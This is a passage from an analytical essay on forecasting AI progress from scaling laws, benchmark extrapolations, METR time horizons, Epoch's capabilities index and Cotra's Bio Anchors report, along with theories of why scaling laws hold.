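In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden applied the two-step method to the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero, and fitted straight lines and sigmoids to accuracy against the logarithm of loss. Finnveden then used Kaplan's formulas to calculate the compute needed to reach each loss.

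Scores in most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored roughly as expected from the smaller models' results. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and a deliberately difficult test of logical inference. Scores on these stayed flat before rising, so Finnveden did not fit straight lines to them.

Finnveden concluded that close-to-optimal performance would require at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion. Models would more likely than not reach it with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better hardware and software might bring that cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Finnveden expected such a model to automate tasks like customer service and routine research assistance, but still to be much worse than people at many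 important tasks.

The method depends on loss being a good proxy for task performance. Finnveden noted that the method would fail if small models trained on a lot of text were systematically better or worse at tasks than large models with the same loss.

Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) tested such forecasts by comparing PaLM's scores with sigmoids fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was right on the trend. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), on the curves for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below the curves for question answering and sentence completion.

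This was a good result for the average, but the test was fairly easy. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, which covers only a small part of the distance to Finnveden's main forecasts. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated PaLM's position on the curve from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Finnveden also expected better algorithms to have raised the scores by then, so an average that only matched the old trend would be slightly disappointing.

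Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, using an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4's average on those four was again on trend. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse on a reading test that involves arithmetic.

**Gwern's estimate.** Gwern tried in 2020 to estimate how far GPT-3 was from predicting text as well as a person. The calculation started from GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 nats and assumed that a person would have about half that loss. Using the compute law from the GPT-3 paper, with x as a multiple of GPT-3's compute, Gwern solved

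2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

and got x ≈ 2.2 million. If the compute of the largest AI projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, a model could reach that level in 2027, which Gwern thought a little unlikely. At 2020 prices it would cost about $10 trillion. If the cost of a fixed level of performance kept halving every 16 months, it would fall to $1 billion by 2038.

The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan's value of 0.050 reduces the multiple from 2.2 million to about 1.2 million. If the loss has a floor above 0.86 nats, no amount of compute would be enough.

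The larger problem is that the target, human-level text prediction, was a poor guide to when models would become good at other things. One reader pointed out that a model could beat people at predicting words without human-level reasoning, by having a superhuman memory or analyzing an author's vocabulary. A model could also match people at other tasks before it matches them at predicting text. Gwern's multiple corresponds to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, or 70,000 times the compute that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Krajewski and colleagues describe models as approaching or exceeding human performance in several domains by 2025, with far less compute than that.

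### Whether one gain predicts the next

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a forum post, tested the simpler idea that if performance on a task improves quickly between a small model and a medium one, it will also improve quickly between the medium model and a large one. For each BIG-Bench task, the post compared the gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with the gain from that model to Gopher, which has 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, as it was for MMLU subjects and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. With three PaLM models, the first gain explained only 4 percent of the variation in the second.

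Several readers blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so luck can easily move a score by several points. Gwern objected that percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, and that comparing one set of models is a single observation, however many tasks it covers.

The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative. Both gains depend on the medium model's score, so a lucky score makes the first gain look larger and the second look smaller. If every task really improved by the same amount and the scores were equally noisy, the correlation would be about −0.5. The author also repeated the Gopher analysis on a scale that spreads out scores near 0 and 100 and again found no correlation.

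Another reader took this as evidence that progress was partly predictable, because some real signal must have offset the negative effect of the noise. A further reply suggested that each task follows a steep sigmoid that starts to rise at an unpredictable model size. Most tasks would then make most of their progress in only one of the two steps, which could give a correlation near zero even with perfect measurements.

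That last explanation fits well with the emergence results. The post also does not conflict with Finnveden's findings, because if scores on different tasks jump at different model sizes, their average can rise steadily even though the latest gain on any one task is a poor guide to the next.

Experienced human forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which they predicted that the best MMLU score would rise from 44 percent to 57 percent by June 2022. It reached 68 percent. They also greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and expected that substantial progress would require better algorithms.

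### Recent tests

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from compute. With Q for accuracy and C for training compute, their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero.

The formula produces the same kind of sudden rise as the 50-token example. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the accuracy. A model family that starts at 0.01 percent accuracy would rise to 1 percent, then 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent. Schaeffer's toy model gives a formula of the same form, because the negative logarithm of p⁵⁰ is 50 times the loss per token. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it matched their data, and have no theory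 of why it works.

They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they fitted the formula to runs that used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted accuracy for runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. GSM8K was the only benchmark with an error above 3 points.

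Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula also did better than the two-step method. Its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They think errors in predicting loss grew when the second step converted loss into accuracy.

These predictions are good, but they don't extrapolate far. The largest held-out run used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and the team excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. The results also depended on the training text. Models trained on general web text, instead of a mixture with added code and mathematics, stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

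OpenAI attempted a longer extrapolation for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company used models trained with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

Lourie and colleagues were much less optimistic. They reexamined 46 tasks from the over-training study by Gadre's team and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, improved and then worsened, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

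The choice of validation text could even reverse a comparison. Models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4, another web dataset, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed better, although the models and their test scores were the same.

Small changes in the experiment also affected whether a trend appeared. CommonsenseQA showed no steady trend in Gadre's data but a clean one in data from another team, whose setup differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second team's data because the team's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

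| | Krajewski and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 popular benchmarks | 46 tasks |
| Prediction based on | Training compute | Loss on a validation text |
| Training data | One main mixture, with a second as a check | Several datasets |
| Weakest results | Left out of the fit | Included |
| Finding | Average error of 2.0 points | 39 percent of tasks predictable |

The findings are easier to reconcile than the titles. Krajewski's team kept the training method fixed and made predictions where models had already begun to succeed, while Lourie's team asked how often a clear trend appears across a wider set of tasks and datasets. A developer can apparently forecast the next few points on a familiar benchmark quite well, but a new task may not behave the same way. Large models may still improve on the tasks outside the 39 percent, because a trend can be missing when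 the models compared are too similar, as with BoolQ. Lourie's team limits its conclusion to current practice and expects that better methods may help.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens throws away useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped scaling laws.

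### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Performance is hardest to forecast on tasks that small models almost always fail. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues made such tasks easier by giving models part of the solution. They measured how accuracy changed with the amount of help and the size of the model, fitted one formula to all the results, and used it to predict how a larger model would do with no help.

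One kind of hint gave the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another gave it the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model with access to the solution influenced the choice of each token. Giving a model more help had much the same effect as making it larger, so a small model's performance with hints gave some indication of how a large model would perform without them.

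The main test used Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints from a stronger model, the models scored near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest scored 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP underestimated the largest model's score by 13 points. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. With hints, the forecast from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP was within 3 points, although the largest model used 1,000 times as much compute.

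Hints also improved forecasts for other model families and for harder tests, including competition mathematics. The median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two small models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100 percent. It scored 12 percent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict some apparently sudden gains. However, the strongest Delphi results averaged three training runs at each smaller budget, and with only one run the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The methods also need a correct worked solution to every problem, so researchers can use them to predict when a model will pass a test that people have already written and solved, but not to discover an ability that nobody has thought to test.

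### Is loss the wrong thing to forecast?

Some critics think the accuracy of loss forecasts is mostly irrelevant. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about new abilities, which follow no comparable law. Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but in their view no known regularity guaranteed that this would continue.

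Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, similarly object in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. One forum commenter made the same point with an imagined conversation in which a forecaster can extend the loss curve to 10 trillion parameters but has no idea what a model of that size could do.

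Narayanan and Kapoor take this gap as a reason not to assume that larger models will keep gaining abilities, while Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a reason to worry that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning. Uncertainty about the link between loss and ability is compatible with both outcomes, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

The recent tests answer part of the objection, so it is too strong to say that abilities are unpredictable in general. Krajewski's results show that accuracy on familiar benchmarks can follow a fairly simple law, at least over a short range. The hint experiments show that a score near zero need not mean a complete lack of information. Finnveden's averages also stayed close to the trend through two new generations of models.

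But these replies rely on measuring abilities directly or adding information about particular tasks, which supports the critics' view that loss alone is not enough. The gap between loss and abilities may also be growing as developers do more training after the initial stage. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that this later training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can perform very differently. Krajewski's formula covers only the initial training.

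In 2020, the loss curve gave forecasters reason to expect that a much larger model would be better at many things. Finnveden showed that they could also use it to roughly forecast average benchmark scores. They could not have used it to predict which abilities a trillion-parameter model would have. The methods that now come closest to predicting this depend on tests and worked solutions that forecasters would have needed to prepare in advance.

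## Extrapolating progress over calendar time

Forecasters usually estimate timing, the last of the five links, by plotting some measure of AI against release dates and extending the line. The result looks like a scaling law, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it doesn't come from controlled training runs. Nobody can rerun 2023 with half the money to see how much of that year's progress came from spending. Forecasters have only one history to fit, usually with one or two dozen leading models, each built partly on what developers learned from earlier ones.

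A trend over time also combines several causes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's estimates of the main ones. Each year companies spend more on chips, the chips get cheaper per operation, and training runs get longer, which together multiply the compute used to train a leading model by about 3.6. Better algorithms make each operation about 3.0 times as useful each year, so "effective compute" grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. If the gain from algorithms fell to 1.5, the total would fall to about 5.4, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier points on the plot. A new kind of training can also make the trend steeper.

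### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks can't track long trends because models go from failing them to solving nearly all of their problems within a few years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combines three sets of tasks, 170 in all, which take a software developer anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the measure of difficulty.

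For each model, METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, a model has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one.

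A second fit puts a straight line through the logarithm of h plotted against release date, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the 2025 data, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who knew the project would be quicker. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. Success also varies among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,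 always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's horizon can depend on very few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it completed about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four, a pattern that a smooth curve fits badly. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from 14 samples.

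### Testing the seven-month doubling

The 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Starting from one hour in March 2025, 20 months of growth at that rate gives

2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

for November 2026. In that month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. On the old trend, models would have reached 27 hours in December 2027.

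A forecast that extended only the most recent part of the trend would have erred in the opposite direction. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that horizons doubled every three months in 2024.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026, starting from one hour |
|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 47 hours |
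| 3 months (2024 alone) | 102 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, 27 hours is almost exactly midway between the first forecast and the last. The table also shows that doubling every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025 would have produced 47 hours, so METR's two figures from November don't fit a single line from that starting point.

METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. The first revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone fell from 188 days to 148, and METR's estimate for all the leading models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

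Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the choice of tasks. METR thought the new set was better, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. This made the newest models' time horizons uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and warns that the recent acceleration may be noise. By May, METR's website described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

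METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

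*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a similar trend on a separate set of machine learning problems, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months. However, it puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

Horizons are much lower on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents could complete an estimated 23 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Putting the middle of each range of task lengths into METR's formula, with β = 1, gives a horizon of just under an hour in March and about three hours in October, roughly a ninth of METR's figure for November.

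Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. The calculation above supports the first claim but not the second, because the horizon it gives doubles every four or five months. But Naam finds that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest. Both findings could be true if agents are learning to do more long tasks occasionally without becoming reliable at short ones.

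METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling-time estimates therefore apply to work with checkable answers.

### The S-curve of early 2026

Growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-curve. In February 2026 three researchers, two of them at the Wharton School, argued that METR's data fitted this pattern at least as well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had classed as leading when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

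h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve had its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, on June 6, 2025.

An S-curve of this form reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been a little over three hours. METR had already published a higher estimate in December 2025, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, the date printed on the paper, and its estimated 12 hours was more than three times the ceiling. Allowing for the new task set might raise the ceiling to about five hours, still far below 12. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people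 announced too early.

The S-curve had looked good partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. By that measure, the S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential 340 (lower is better). But an error of 10 percent on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squares, while an error of 100 percent on a two-minute horizon adds only 4, so the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which give equal weight to equal ratios. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that comparing the two scores was unfair. They also wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, so the list of failed predictions is somewhat harsh on them.

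They had a point about fragility. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the newer task set and finds that they match past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR gives a related reason for not using an S-curve. When the data cover only the lower left of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

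The paper's second model treats an AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning training, which teaches the AI to work through a problem at length before answering. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing at close to an exponential rate until the last one levels off. A long straight line on METR's chart could therefore reflect a series of separate inventions, each driving growth as the previous one leveled off, and it would continue only if developers kept finding new ones. This second model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and predicted a plateau soon after. METR's November figures show no sign of a plateau, although five months is a short time in which to see one.

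### The bend in Epoch's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year.

A forecaster in June 2024 who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points and added 6 a year would have predicted about 142 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The forecast would have been about 20 points too low, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The error came from a kind of training that none of the models on the chart in June 2024 had used.

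Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the bend more carefully, using the index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset, scored the curves' predictions for later models, and repeated this as they added data. On the first three datasets, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best.

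This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data at once, as in the Wharton paper, but it doesn't show what caused the bend. Over the same few months, developers began to use far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to give models more compute for each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up are also weighted toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

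The size of the bend depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike degrees Celsius, the units of AI ability measures are not constant in size, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down have no firm meaning. The index can show that Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5, but it is a matter of convention whether 12 points at that level represent the same improvement as 12 points lower down.

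People who knew why the trend had sped up still couldn't say how long the faster pace would last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, attributed it to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizable share of all spending on compute. In November the doubling time was 3.6 months, which was still tenfold growth a year.

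By then, the use of AI in AI research had become another cause of faster progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that progress in the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The faster rate appears only when the company's unreleased models are included, and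 an outside forecaster wouldn't have had data on those.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and Todd himself.

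| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80 percent reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
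| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts overall. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described, although it underestimated revenue.

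The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had estimated a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

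Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. On a curve that rises by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it looks negligible.

These misses are less independent than they look in a table, because faster-than-expected progress in reasoning models could account for nearly all of them. Most of the questions also concern things that are easy to count. Todd and other forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now were right. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

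Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, had the same experience over a much shorter period. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December. Within weeks, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

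### The wrong input in Cotra's 2020 report

Cotra's best-known forecast, a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, instead used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute and data artificial general intelligence (AGI) should require. AGI here means AI about as capable as a person. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends this approach for tasks that AI can't do at all. Erdil argues that extending a trend works badly for those tasks, but fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree.

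The report started from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. Cotra made several guesses at the compute AGI would need, some of them based on the brain, and combined them in a weighted average. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. At a constant rate of growth, the waiting time is

years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(annual growth)

Cotra's central estimate fell in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks this was about twenty years too late, although her report was close to right on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Its worst error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when Epoch later estimated 200 percent.

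Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for AGI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so she should have shortened the halving time instead. Cotra wrote in her report that she had researched this part of the model least.

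Suppose, for example, that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, and that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year.

| Annual gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| 1.7 (halving every 16 months) | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| 3.0 (Epoch's estimate) | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Changing one input brings the date forward by six years, and using the AlexNet figure without adjustment would have fixed less than half of the error. Six years is well short of twenty, so other parts of the calculation must matter too. For instance, Cotra left out the growing length of training runs. Alexander's verdict also compares the report with newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong.

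A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post doubted that a single bad input was to blame. The commenter suggested that social pressure might have favored a respectable date in the 2050s, in which case Cotra would have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had almost no room to do this, because the AlexNet study was essentially the only usable evidence and her other inputs were about right. The commenter answered that Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022 by making about five changes to the model, none of which was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

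## Reasons to expect a trend to continue or stop

Anyone who extrapolates assumes that a pattern will hold beyond the data. Sometimes forecasters know enough about its cause to work out where it should end. For example, an epidemic slows once most people have caught the disease, so the size of the population helps forecast the slowdown. Without such knowledge, a forecaster can only point to how long the pattern has lasted.

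Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws without a theory to explain them. Researchers have since proposed several theories and compared at least three with real language models.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an explanation within months, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They treat a network as an approximation of a smooth function of d variables, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For a language model, the variables are the features of a passage that matter for predicting the next token.

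Picture all possible inputs as a cube in d dimensions. The network divides it into smaller cubes with sides of length s and makes a separate approximation in each. The number of small cubes is

N = s^(−d)

and it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the approximation in each cube is linear, its error is proportional to s². Loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d). The exponent of the scaling law should therefore be about 4/d.

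Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would make d about 53. Halving the sides of the cubes would then take 2⁵³ times as many parameters, or about 9 quadrillion. Going from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, Kaplan's entire range, shrinks the sides by only 24 percent, and going on to a trillion shrinks them by another 12 percent. If this theory is right, a trillion-parameter model does much the same thing as a small one at slightly finer resolution. That would be a good reason to measure the extrapolation on a logarithmic axis.

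The theory did well in artificial tests. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, which let them control the dimension, d. The exponents closely matched 4/d. When they added together a function of three inputs and a separate function of six, the exponent depended on the one with more inputs, as the theory predicts. Simple image classifiers also fitted the theory well.

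The language model fitted the theory much less well. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters from the distances between its internal representations of different passages. They got more than 90 instead of 53. The theory allows this, because the exponent can be larger than 4/d if the data have some simple hidden structure, but 4/d is then only a minimum and a poor basis for a forecast. With d at 90, the exponent could be as low as 0.044. At that value, a thousandfold increase from 1.5 billion parameters would lower the loss from 2.30 to 1.69 nats, compared with 1.36 at the measured exponent. The method of estimating d also becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a number, so the true mismatch may be larger.

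According to this theory, the power law ends when the loss nears its floor or the model runs out of text. It could also end if the data, like a pancake, have a dimension so thin that only very large models can resolve it. The exponent would then change at a size that could not be predicted from small models.

Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues extended the theory to limited data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). When text is plentiful, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. When the amount of text is fixed and the model keeps growing, the loss approaches a limit set by the text, and the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width, whatever the data are like. An exponent measured with plentiful text is therefore a poor guide to what happens when text runs short. In their image experiments, switching datasets or adding noise changed the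 exponent considerably, and the match between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard datasets than in artificial tests.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. A model has either learned a piece or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the kth most useful skill helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a + 1)). After a model has learned the first n skills, the combined share of all the others is proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, which gives

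L − E ∝ N^(−a)

where E is the loss floor.

This would explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. As networks grew, their loss on each puzzle dropped abruptly at a certain size, but their average loss over all the puzzles followed a power law.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of public language models. Across the six smaller models tested, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit the line, and the paper left it out. That exponent implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083, so a skill ten times further down the frequency ranking comes up about a twelfth as often. To check this, the paper took 10,000 tokens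 that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly they would change the model's parameters in training. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24.

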